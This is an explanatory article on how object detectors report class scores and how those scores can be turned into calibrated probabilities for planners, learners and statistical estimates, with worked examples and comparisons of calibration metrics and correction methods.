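# Uncertain object recognition: passing a detector's class probabilities to planning, learning and inference

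## What does an object detector report?

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in an image and assigns each one to a class, such as person, bicycle or car. Today's detectors are almost always neural networks trained on photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots, security cameras and wildlife surveys use detectors. Usually another program, called a downstream model, uses the detector's output. It might be a planner that decides whether to brake, or a statistical model that estimates how many deer live in a forest.

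A detector reports each object as a detection, which consists of a bounding box and one or more class scores. Each score, called a confidence score, is a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but may not be one. Most software outputs only the highest-scoring class and its score for each box. If the network scored an object 0.6 for pedestrian and 0.2 for cyclist, the downstream model receives "pedestrian, 0.6". Many downstream models also discard the 0.6 and use a one-hot label, with probability 1 for pedestrian and 0 for every other class.

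Passing on the full list of class probabilities takes little computation. Whether it helps depends on what the numbers mean, which varies between detectors.

### From an image to a list of detections

The last layers of the network, called the detection head, produce far more boxes than there are objects. *Detection Head*, a glossary entry from Ultralytics, which maintains a widely used family of YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors, describes the output as a box and a score for each class at every candidate location. Ultralytics says its current release, YOLO26, produces 8,400 candidates for an image 640 pixels square. A model trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, gives each candidate four box coordinates and 80 class scores, for a total of 705,600 numbers per image.

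A short routine, whose code Ultralytics publishes, then cuts these down. It drops every candidate whose best class score is 0.25 or lower. For each remaining candidate, it keeps the best class and its score and deletes the other 79 scores. Then it removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next highest-scoring box still left. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Ultralytics sets the IoU limit at 0.5 by default and returns at most 300 detections, each a row of six numbers (four coordinates, a confidence score and a class number), for a total of at most 1,800 numbers.

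Some newer designs need no duplicate removal. RT-DETR, which researchers at Baidu released in 2023, selects 300 of the image features it has extracted and uses them as starting points, or queries. Each query yields one box with its class scores, and training matches each real object to a single query. YOLO26 has a second head that works similarly, but according to Ultralytics' *New Release*, version 8.4.142 makes NMS the default to improve accuracy. The gain on COCO is small. The smallest YOLO26 model reaches a mean average precision (the usual accuracy score for detectors, out of 100) of 40.9 with NMS and 40.1 without it, and the largest reaches 57.5 with NMS and 56.9 without it.

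This setting also affects which class probabilities are available when a user exports the model to run in other software. The default export keeps one score per class for every candidate, while the NMS-free export contains only one confidence score and class number per detection.

### Softmax, sigmoid and objectness

The network first gives each class k an unbounded number z_k, its logit. Detectors differ in how they turn logits into scores.

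Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015 that remains a common baseline, proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies each region with a softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum runs over the object classes plus a background class for regions with no object. The scores add up to 1, so a higher score for one class means a lower total for the others. Detectron2, Meta's detection library, uses the same arrangement.

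YOLOv8 and RT-DETR instead pass each logit through a sigmoid on its own:

s_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

Each score now belongs to a separate yes-or-no question, such as whether a pedestrian is present. The scores need not sum to 1, so 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 are possible, and so are 0.9 and 0.8. According to a comment in the code of Kornia, an open-source vision library, RT-DETR scores classes this way because its developers trained it with focal loss, a training objective that treats every class as its own yes-or-no problem and puts less weight on easy cases.

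This difference affects any measure of uncertainty. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, which compares uncertainty methods on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, uses two formulas for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For Faster R-CNN, it computes the entropy of the whole class distribution and reports about 0.80 on COCO with one of its methods. For YOLOv8, it averages the entropies of the separate yes-or-no questions for each class and reports about 0.009. Most of that gap comes from the averaging. If a box has one class at 0.6 and 79 classes near zero, the question for the first class has an entropy of 0.97 bits, but averaging over all 80 classes reduces this to 0.012. The two figures are therefore not evidence that YOLOv8 is the more certain detector.

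Older YOLO versions, such as YOLOv5, also estimate objectness, the chance that a box holds any object, and multiply it by the class score. The product combines uncertainty about whether there is an object with uncertainty about its class. A final score of 0.6 can come from a box that certainly holds an object with a 0.6 chance of being a pedestrian, or from a box with a 0.6 chance of holding an object that would certainly be a pedestrian. The current Ultralytics head code has no objectness output but lists YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 among the models it supports, so the version name alone is not enough to determine what a score means.

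An open-vocabulary detector takes its classes as text from the user rather than from a fixed list, and scores how well each image region matches each phrase. OWL-ViT gives every candidate box one sigmoid score per phrase. Grounding DINO scores each box against every word fragment of the prompt, and applies one cutoff to the boxes and another to the words that form the label. These scores change with the wording of the prompt. A cyclist matches both "person" and "cyclist", so if the prompt lists both, dividing the scores by their sum would be a mistake.

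Default score cutoffs vary as much as the scores do. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn* sets a cutoff of 0.05 and allows up to 100 detections per image. The worked example in Hugging Face's *RT-DETR* uses 0.3. Roboflow's RF-DETR, a newer detector of the same general type as RT-DETR, has a default of 0.5 according to its documentation hosted by Mintlify.

| Detector | Class scores | Cutoff | Duplicate removal | Documentation |
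|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Softmax with background | 0.05 | NMS within each class, IoU 0.5 | PyTorch |
| YOLO26 | Independent sigmoids | 0.25 | NMS within each class, IoU 0.5 | Ultralytics |
| RT-DETR | Independent sigmoids | 0.3 (example setting) | None | Hugging Face |
| RF-DETR | Independent sigmoids | 0.5 | None | Mintlify |

The two defaults probably differ tenfold because they serve different purposes. Keeping weak candidates raises a detector's score on accuracy benchmarks, whereas a person looking at boxes drawn on a photograph wants few false ones. Neither default was chosen for use with a downstream model.

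### Separating "is it there?" from "what is it?"

The existence probability is the probability that a detection corresponds to any real object. It is separate from the class probabilities, which sum to 1 and give the probability of each class if the object exists.

If a detector uses a softmax that includes background, the existence probability is 1 minus the background score. Dividing each remaining score by that number gives the class probabilities given that an object exists. A detector with an objectness score outputs the existence estimate separately. Independent sigmoids supply neither quantity, so a user has to construct both from assumptions.

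Suppose a detector gives a box sigmoid scores of 0.6 for pedestrian, 0.2 for cyclist and 0.1 for motorcyclist. If each score is the true probability that an object of that class occupies the box, and the classes are mutually exclusive, then the existence probability is the sum of the scores, 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. Dividing each score by 0.9 gives class probabilities of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

Now suppose instead that the three scores are independent judgments. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.71. That figure includes impossible cases in which the same object is both a pedestrian and a cyclist. Throwing those out leaves four cases:

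- nothing there: 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288
- pedestrian only: 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432
- cyclist only: 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.072
- motorcyclist only: 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.032

The probabilities of the cases total 0.824. The three cases with an object account for 0.536, so the existence probability is 0.536 / 0.824 = 0.65. This exclusion rule is equivalent to a softmax over the three logits and a background logit fixed at zero.

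| Conversion | Exists | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Motorcyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score only | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum rule | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Exclusion rule | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The same three scores can give a planner an existence probability anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90, depending on how they are converted. Long class lists make the problem worse. With 77 more classes at 0.005 each, the sum rule gives an impossible existence probability of 1.285. The exclusion rule gives 0.69, but it spreads 17% of the class probability over 77 classes that the network scored as very unlikely. The exclusion rule is the safer default because its result never exceeds 1. The way to test either rule is to compare its results with counts from labelled images taken where the detector will be used.

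Both rules also treat a score as a measure of class membership alone. RT-DETR's training includes varifocal loss, which uses the overlap between the predicted box and the true box as the target score for the correct class. A pedestrian can therefore score 0.6 because the predicted box fits badly, even when the class is not in doubt.

"Exists" also has a narrow meaning, which is that an object from the class list is present. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (Bhatt, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) points out that a detector learns to treat unlabelled objects in its training images as background. A low existence probability for a fallen mattress on the road is therefore no evidence that the road is clear.

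### What the usual output leaves out

Simplifying a detector's output first removes the probabilities of the runner-up classes. For example, "pedestrian, 0.6" doesn't show whether the remaining 0.4 belongs to a cyclist, who may swerve into the lane, or to a stationary signpost.

Faster R-CNN handles runners-up differently. The torchvision code, archived as Debian's *roi_heads.py*, drops the background score and turns every remaining class score of a region into its own detection. It then runs NMS within each class, so one ambiguous figure can come out as a pedestrian at 0.6 and a cyclist at 0.2, in two nearly identical boxes. Because nothing in the output links the boxes, a downstream model that counts rows will count two road users.

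The boxes that NMS deletes also hold information. Harakeh, Smart and Waslander (2019) observe in *BayesOD* that greedy NMS assumes the candidate with the highest individual score is also the best estimate given all the candidates for that object. Their method instead treats the overlapping boxes as repeated measurements and merges them. Using the extra boxes does not automatically help. An earlier method that simply clustered them and computed their spread had the worst accuracy and the worst uncertainty estimates of the approaches they compared. NMS can also remove a real object. If two people stand so close that their boxes overlap by more than the limit, NMS deletes the lower-scoring box and the detector reports only one person.

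The output omits objects that score below the cutoff, so a cyclist who scored 0.24 looks the same as an empty stretch of road. A downstream model that treats a missing detection as an absent object will sometimes be wrong, and the output doesn't show how often. *DETRs Beat YOLOs* (Zhao, 2024) plots predictions for the same photographs under several cutoffs and shows that YOLOv8's results depend on both the confidence cutoff and the IoU limit.

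Some of this information is easy to recover. The NMS function from Ultralytics can optionally return each surviving box's position in the raw output, where a user can look up all 80 scores. In Hugging Face's example code, the RT-DETR model returns its raw outputs before a separate step applies the cutoff. Torchvision takes more work, and *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* had to rewrite the post-processing function to keep the full class vectors. None of these changes recovers an object for which the network produced no usable candidate.

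### What a probability would have to mean

Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so about 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8 are correct. Normalising scores to sum to 1 gives them the form of a distribution but does not calibrate them.

A calibrated probability can still reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the sensor data itself, so more training data would not reduce it. Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, give the examples of a camera at night and a distant object from which a laser scanner receives only a few reflections. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Their example is a motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities but very rare in Western Europe. More training images of tricycles would reduce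 this uncertainty.

Formally, the prediction for class y given image x and training data D averages over all the network weights W that the data allow:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

The factor p(y | x, W) represents aleatoric uncertainty, and p(W | D) represents epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary detector runs once with one set of weights, so its class scores contain only the first factor.

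Suppose five separately trained networks process an image of a blurred figure, and each gives pedestrian 0.5 and cyclist 0.5. The uncertainty then comes from the image, which is ambiguous. If instead some give pedestrian 1.0 and others cyclist 1.0, the average may again be close to even, but the uncertainty comes from the networks' training. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring how much the networks disagree, which takes time. Feng and colleagues cite about five networks as enough for such an ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, typically 10 to 50 times per image.

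Combining a detector's output with other knowledge requires Bayes' rule:

P(class | image) = P(image | class) × P(class) / P(image)

P(class) is the prior, the probability of the class before anyone sees the image. P(image | class) is the likelihood, the probability of such an image if the object belongs to that class. P(class | image) is the posterior, the probability of the class given the image. Suppose that cyclists produce a dim, upright shape twice as often as pedestrians do. On a pavement with nine pedestrians for every cyclist, the posterior odds of pedestrian to cyclist are 9 × 1 to 1 × 2, so the shape is a pedestrian with probability 0.82. On a cycle path with one pedestrian for every four cyclists, the odds for the same shape are 1 to 8, and the probability falls to 0.11.

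A softmax output behaves like a posterior whose prior is the class frequencies in the training images. A downstream model that treats it as a likelihood and multiplies it by its own prior counts those frequencies twice. BayesOD draws sample labels from the network's class distribution, treats them as observations and adds them to an explicit prior count for each class. For example, if three classes each have a prior count of one and ten draws give 7, 2 and 1 labels, the posterior probabilities are 8/13, 3/13 and 2/13, or about 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. A stronger prior would move these probabilities further from the network's output.

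### What each downstream model needs

A planner chooses actions for a car or robot. It needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, including unlikely classes that would be harmful to ignore. To update the belief, it also needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each detector result, including no detection, for each possible true state. Bhatt and colleagues note that software that works in three dimensions cannot directly use box uncertainty in pixels, and they argue for expressing uncertainty in the terms of the task that will use it.

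Motion predictors forecast where each road user will go. Pedestrians and cyclists move differently, so a predictor can use class probabilities to weight several possible paths, provided that the probabilities are matched to the same object from frame to frame. A label that flips between pedestrian and cyclist ten times a second is worse for prediction than a steady probability of 0.6 for one of the two classes.

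A robot building a map sees the same chair from many angles and has to merge the detections into one entry. To do this, it needs likelihoods, or posteriors with a known prior that it can divide out. It also needs a record of where the camera pointed but the detector found nothing, which a list of detections does not contain.

A learner is a model that trains on the detector's output instead of human labels. It can use class probabilities as softer training targets or give doubtful examples less weight. The cutoff is a particular problem for learners because it disproportionately removes small, dark and unusual examples.

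For a statistical estimate, such as a count of deer in camera-trap photographs, individual mistakes matter less than whether they cancel out. If 100 detections each have a calibrated 0.6 probability of being a deer, the expected number of deer is 60. Counting only the detections above a cutoff would give 100 deer with a cutoff of 0.5 and zero with a cutoff of 0.7. The estimate also requires the rate at which the detector misses deer altogether, measured separately on photographs that a person has checked.

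## Are a detector's scores probabilities, and can they be corrected?

A detector's raw scores usually do not match how often its detections are correct. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) found that the scores of a Faster R-CNN differed from the share of correct detections by 19 percentage points on average. A simple correction, fitted on labelled images that the detector had not trained on, cut the gap to about 1 point. Later work has found similar results for many detectors. Nearly all of this work concerns the one score attached to each detection, and there is much less evidence about the probabilities of the other classes.

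### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions:

ECE = Σ_n (N_n / N) × |acc(n) − conf(n)|

Here N_n is the number of predictions in group n, N is the total, acc(n) is the share that are correct and conf(n) is the average confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 cropped photographs of road users:

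| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 27 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 165 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 400 | 0.90 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives 0.003 + 0.020 + 0.045 + 0.040 = 0.108, which many papers write as 10.8. This classifier is overconfident in every group, so its curve on a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, would lie below the diagonal.

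Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single prediction with confidence 0.7 is always off, by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Ten such predictions are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right.

Lane counts 82 calibration metrics, a number that reflects problems with ECE. ECE's value depends on the number and width of the groups, and errors can cancel within a group. For example, a detector might give a score of 0.7 to equal numbers of nearby and distant pedestrians, when 90% of the nearby detections and 50% of the distant ones are real. The group is 70% correct overall, so its gap is zero, but a planner would still use 0.7 for a distant pedestrian when the correct probability is 0.5.

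### Correct detections and missed objects

Accuracy is easy to count for a classifier because it gives one answer per image. A detector gives a variable number of boxes, and its final output does not show which candidates it rejected. Küppers and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with precision, the share of reported detections that are correct.

"Correct" here means that the class is right and the box overlaps a labelled object by more than a chosen limit. With an IoU limit of 0.6, Küppers and colleagues measured an error of 19.2 for Faster R-CNN and 11.7 for R-FCN, a related design. Raising the limit to 0.75 increased the errors to 32.5 and 26.1, although the boxes and scores were the same. A statement such as "this detection is correct with probability 0.8" is therefore incomplete without the limit. For a planner deciding whether to brake, a real pedestrian matters even if the box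 fits badly, so a low limit is probably more suitable.

The same position error also lowers IoU more for small objects. If a predicted box is 3 pixels too far to the left, its IoU with the true box is 0.90 when the boxes are 60 pixels square, but only 0.33 when they are 6 pixels square, and the smaller detection counts as wrong. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which deals with tiny people in infrared drone images, argues that IoU fails as a definition of correctness at this scale and replaces it with a distance measure that does not depend on size.

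Missed objects are a harder problem because they have no scores to check. Suppose a set of images contains 100 pedestrians, and a detector reports ten, each with a score of 0.9, of which nine are real. Its calibration error is zero, even though it missed 91 pedestrians. The confidence cutoff also affects calibration error, because it determines which detections are counted. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) compared five detectors on COCO. Of the five, RS R-CNN had the highest calibration error at a cutoff of 0.3 and the lowest at 0.7.

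### Detection ECE and localisation-aware ECE

Detection ECE (D-ECE), which Küppers and colleagues introduced, has the same form as ECE with precision in place of accuracy:

D-ECE = Σ_n (N_n / N) × |prec(n) − conf(n)|

The full version of D-ECE groups detections by box position (x and y), width and height as well as by confidence. This reveals errors that cancel out when averaged across positions and sizes, but it needs a lot of data. Dividing each of the five quantities into five intervals makes 3,125 groups, and the original paper leaves out any group with fewer than eight detections. Many later papers group by confidence alone but still call the result D-ECE, so D-ECE figures from different papers may not be comparable.

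D-ECE does not distinguish a box that barely passes the overlap limit from one that fits perfectly. *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) introduced localisation-aware ECE (LaECE) to take the fit into account:

LaECE = (1/K) Σ_c Σ_j (N_cj / N_c) × |conf(c,j) − prec(c,j) × IoU(c,j)|

The inner sum runs over confidence groups j within class c, and IoU(c,j) is the average overlap of the correct boxes. The outer sum averages over the K classes, so a common class such as "person" does not dominate. If 80% of a group of cyclist detections are correct, with an average IoU of 0.75, their scores should be 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 under LaECE. A detector that scores them 0.8 has an error on this group of 0 under D-ECE and 0.2 under LaECE.

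*Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) showed that D-ECE and its localisation-aware version are cases of one definition. A function converts each box's overlap into a degree of correctness between 0 and 1, and each score should equal the average correctness of the boxes that receive it. D-ECE uses a function that steps from 0 to 1 at the overlap limit, while the localisation-aware version uses the overlap itself as the degree of correctness.

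Kuzucu and colleagues prefer a variant, LaECE0, that has no overlap limit. Under LaECE0, a box with an IoU of 0.48 should score 0.48, whereas under LaECE with the usual limit of 0.5 it should score 0. They also warn against averaging D-ECE over several overlap limits, as Popordanoska and colleagues did. For example, a box with an IoU of 0.6 and a score of p counts as correct under a limit of 0.5, so its error is 1 − p, but counts as wrong under a limit of 0.75, so its error is p. The average of the two errors is 0.5 whatever the score.

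Localisation-aware measures have a drawback for downstream models. A score calibrated under LaECE0 predicts how well the box fits and is no longer the probability that a pedestrian is there. The predicted fit may be useful to a robot arm reaching for a cup, but a planner that needs an existence probability should use scores corrected under D-ECE with a low overlap limit.

Neither D-ECE nor LaECE counts missed objects. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) proposes an alternative that computes a calibration error for each real object. Both standard measures are still used, for example in *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of 3D detectors.

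### Probabilities of the other classes

ECE, D-ECE and LaECE normally use only the score of the reported class, which can hide large errors in the rest of the distribution. Suppose a detector gives each of 100 boxes a probability of 0.6 for pedestrian and 0.4 for cyclist, and the objects are actually 60 pedestrians, 10 cyclists and 30 signposts. The top-label calibration error is zero, but a planner that uses the full distribution overestimates the chance of a cyclist by a factor of four and assigns zero probability to a signpost.

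Lane distinguishes three standards of calibration. Top-label calibration requires only the highest probability to match how often the predicted class is correct. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each class, taken separately, to match how often that class occurs. Full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match at once, so among all objects given 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes, the classes should occur in those proportions. A planner would ideally have fully calibrated probabilities, but testing for full calibration directly is impractical with 80 classes because few objects share the same list.

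Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, measured class-wise calibration on Faster R-CNN and on DETR, the first widely used transformer detector. Their calibration errors are root-mean-square gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency. On images of giraffes and elephants, Faster R-CNN had a top-label error of 0.061 and a class-wise error of 0.140, compared with 0.019 and 0.053 for DETR. Both detectors were overconfident on the object classes and underconfident on the background class, so averaging the calibration curves over classes made them look better calibrated than they were.

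With all 80 COCO classes, however, Faster R-CNN's class-wise error was lower than its top-label error, at 0.036 against 0.087. This is probably because most classes receive a probability near zero for most boxes, and these many tiny gaps hide the few large ones. A low class-wise error on a long class list is therefore weak evidence that the runner-up probabilities are right. A better test uses only the cases in which a class that matters, such as cyclist, received a probability between perhaps 0.05 and 0.5.

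Duplicate removal changes calibration too. Faster R-CNN's scores for object classes were underconfident in the raw output and overconfident after the usual post-processing. On a set of ten traffic classes, the class-wise calibration error rose from 0.030 before post-processing to 0.085 after it. Part of this increase arises because Huseljic and colleagues let several raw boxes match the same object but allowed only one match after duplicate removal. Anyone who takes full class vectors from the raw output cannot reuse a correction fitted on the final detections.

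### Proper scoring rules

A model can have an ECE of zero and be nearly useless. If 60% of road users at a crossing are pedestrians and 40% are cyclists, a model that outputs 0.6 for pedestrian and 0.4 for cyclist, whatever the image shows, is perfectly calibrated. A second model that gives 0.9 to one of the two classes and is right 90% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but far more useful.

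The two models differ in negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true class. The first model's NLL is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67 and the second's is 0.33. Their Brier scores, which add up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true one-hot label, are 0.48 and 0.18.

Unlike ECE, NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. NLL penalizes confident mistakes without limit. It is 4.6 if the true class received a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 if it received 0.0001, while the Brier score for one prediction can never exceed 2. NLL is therefore the more sensitive measure when a downstream model must not rule out a dangerous class.

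These scores can also include missed objects. Huseljic and colleagues count each missed object as a prediction that puts all its probability on background. The true class then has zero probability, which makes the NLL infinite unless the software sets a minimum probability. Any finite NLL therefore depends on that minimum.

The choice of measure can change which correction looks best. *When to Act* (2026) tested corrections on a network that predicts a person's next action for an assistive robot. Temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.071 and an NLL of 2.22, while Platt scaling gave a worse ECE (0.085) but a better NLL (2.06). Isotonic regression had the best ECE, 0.039, but it changed only the probability of the top class and so had no comparable NLL. *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty* (2023) found a similar conflict when correcting a detector's uncertainty about box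 coordinates, where tuning for either ECE or NLL raised the other. NLL is the better guide for a planner that uses the whole distribution, and class-wise calibration plots can show where the errors are.

### Temperature, Platt and isotonic correction

The simplest corrections do not change the trained network. They use labelled images that the detector has not trained on, compare its scores with whether its detections were correct, and fit a function that converts raw scores into better ones. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) stresses that the detector's own training images are unsuitable for this, because it performs better on them than on other images.

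Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the logits are 3 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for background. With T = 1, which changes nothing, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With T = 2 they are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The order of the classes stays the same, so the reported label does too. The chosen T is the one that gives the lowest NLL on the labelled images. If a two-class detector gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 for each of ten objects and is right about seven, the best value is T = 2.59. It turns 0.9 into 0.7 and lowers the NLL from 0.76 to 0.61.

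*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which made temperature scaling popular, called it the simplest and fastest option for image classifiers and often the most effective. It suits detectors less well because it can only push a single sigmoid score towards 0.5 or away from it. If a detector is overconfident at both 0.3 and 0.8, no value of the temperature T will lower both scores.

Platt scaling adds a shift. It converts a score p back to its logit, multiplies by a, adds b and applies the sigmoid again:

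p′ = σ(a × σ⁻¹(p) + b)

| Raw score | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 1, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling for two classes is Platt scaling with the shift b set to 0. Including the shift can make a large difference. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) used the confidence scores of the detectors Faster R-CNN and CenterNet to judge whether a region of an image was occupied. For test regions of one size, the ECE was 0.9915 without correction, 0.5435 with temperature scaling and 0.0023 with Platt scaling. The correction did not carry over when the size of the regions changed, and the corrected scores were then about as bad as the raw ones. A detector also gives no probability that a given region is empty, which a planner would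 need to find a clear path.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability of being correct. Suppose four equally large groups of detections, in order of rising score, are 20%, 50%, 40% and 80% correct. The drop from 50% to 40% violates this assumption, so the method merges those two groups and gives both a probability of 0.45. The result is a step function with values 0.20, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.80. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs more labelled data than Platt scaling, and different scores on the same step become tied.

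*Can We Trust You?* (Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested two of these methods on a detector that finds cars in laser-scanner data. Temperature scaling reduced the classification ECE from 0.109 to 0.041, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.005. The detector was overconfident at scores below 0.7 and underconfident above. Temperature scaling always switches between lowering and raising scores at 0.5, so it could not match this pattern, while isotonic regression could. The images for fitting and testing came from the same dataset, which favours isotonic regression because it is more flexible.

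Wrong labels distort any of these corrections. If 90 of 100 detections are correct but the annotators missed five of those 90 objects, the correction learns a precision of 0.85 instead of 0.90. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a thesis on medical images, Penso (2025) found that calibration methods are more sensitive to wrong labels than network training is.

### Correcting the whole class distribution

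Platt scaling and isotonic regression, as described so far, change one score, but a downstream model that uses class probabilities needs every class's score corrected. For a detector with independent sigmoids, one can fit a separate function for each class if the data include that class's scores on boxes where it ranked second or third. Each corrected score then estimates the probability that an object of that class is in the box, as the sum rule for existence probability requires.

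If a softmax detector's class probabilities are corrected separately, they may no longer add up to 1, and dividing them by their new total changes the corrected values again. Methods that adjust the whole vector avoid this. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and shift. Dirichlet calibration adds a small layer that mixes the logarithms of all the class probabilities. It can therefore learn, for instance, that a high motorcyclist score often means a cyclist. For 80 classes and background, temperature scaling has 1 parameter, vector scaling has 162 and Dirichlet calibration has 6,642. Rare classes may have too few examples to fit that many parameters.

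Huseljic and colleagues cite evidence from image classification that temperature scaling improves the calibration of the top probability but leaves the others poorly calibrated. Researchers invented Dirichlet calibration for this reason. Huseljic and colleagues also observed that detector research often looked only at the top probability. For now, a user who needs the other probabilities to be calibrated will have to test them.

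### Box position and size

A correction that uses only the score gives a distant pedestrian and a near one the same probability if both score 0.7. Küppers and colleagues found that R-FCN's calibration error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the pavement first appears. Their correction uses the bounding box's centre, width and height as well as the score. The simplest version is a logistic regression with one weight for each input. More flexible versions also model how the inputs vary together.

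The results for SSD, an older and faster detector, show why it is worth including box size in the correction. A Platt correction that used only the score brought the overall error down to 1.3, but it barely reduced the error measured separately for boxes of different widths and heights, from 11.4 to 10.7. A correction that also used width and height cut that error to 4.7. For Faster R-CNN, the extra inputs helped less, lowering the same kind of error from 5.3 to 4.1. All figures are averages over 20 random splits of COCO's validation images, with 70% of the images used for fitting and the rest for testing.

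A good overall D-ECE is therefore not enough for a downstream model that treats near and far objects differently, as most planners do. The easiest check is to compute D-ECE separately for small, medium and large boxes.

### Calibration during training

Another approach adds a term to the training loss that penalises miscalibration. Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023), in *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, argue that correcting scores after training is restrictive because it requires spare labelled images, which are not always available. Their loss term also applies to the scores of classes that the detector does not report.

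The method uses Monte Carlo dropout during training and computes each class score's average over the runs and how much it varies. It combines the average and the stability of the score into one number per class. The first part of the added loss compares the average of that number over a batch of images with the share of objects that belong to the class. The second part compares each box's overlap with the stability of its coordinates.

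Popordanoska and colleagues showed that the class and box terms in losses of this form can mismeasure calibration error. The class term averages over the batch before taking the difference, so overconfident and underconfident detections cancel, and the term can be zero for a badly calibrated detector. The box term takes the difference for each detection separately, so it stays above zero even for a well-calibrated detector. They proved that the first kind of term never exceeds the true calibration error and the second never falls below it. Their own loss compares each score with a weighted average of the results for detections with similar scores, and its value approaches the true calibration error as the amount of data grows.

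Several papers reported that calibrating a detector with a training loss works better than correcting its scores after training. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) reported that its loss, BPC, outperformed strong baselines on six datasets. *Cal-DETR* (2023) reported that its method gave a transformer detector lower calibration errors than earlier losses or temperature scaling did. A flaw in these comparisons affected the conclusion.

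### The comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues

Kuzucu and colleagues noticed that the earlier papers, which tried only temperature scaling, had fitted it on images from a different dataset. For detectors trained and tested on COCO, the fitting images came from Objects365, another collection of everyday photographs. Kuzucu and colleagues instead split COCO's validation set at random, fitted the corrections on one part and tested them on the other. They also adapted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to detection and left out low-scoring boxes, which would otherwise dominate the fit.

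The main test used Deformable DETR, a faster-training version of DETR, at the customary cutoff of 0.3. The errors are in percentage points.

| Method | D-ECE | LaECE | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8 | 13.2 | 44.1 |
| BPC, during training | 9.8 | 13.1 | 43.6 |
| Cal-DETR, during training | 8.7 | 12.9 | 44.4 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 | 44.1 |
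| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 | 43.7 |

Both corrections gave a D-ECE more than 7 points lower than the best training method, and they required almost no computation. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on Objects365 instead, the D-ECE was 14.2, which is worse than with no correction. The choice of images used for fitting therefore mattered more than the choice of method.

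In the same table, a correction fitted for D-ECE made LaECE worse than in the raw detector, and the one fitted for LaECE had a D-ECE of 10.2, worse than Cal-DETR's 8.7. The advantage of correcting scores after training therefore depends on fitting the correction for the measure used in the test, so a user has to decide what the score should mean before fitting one.

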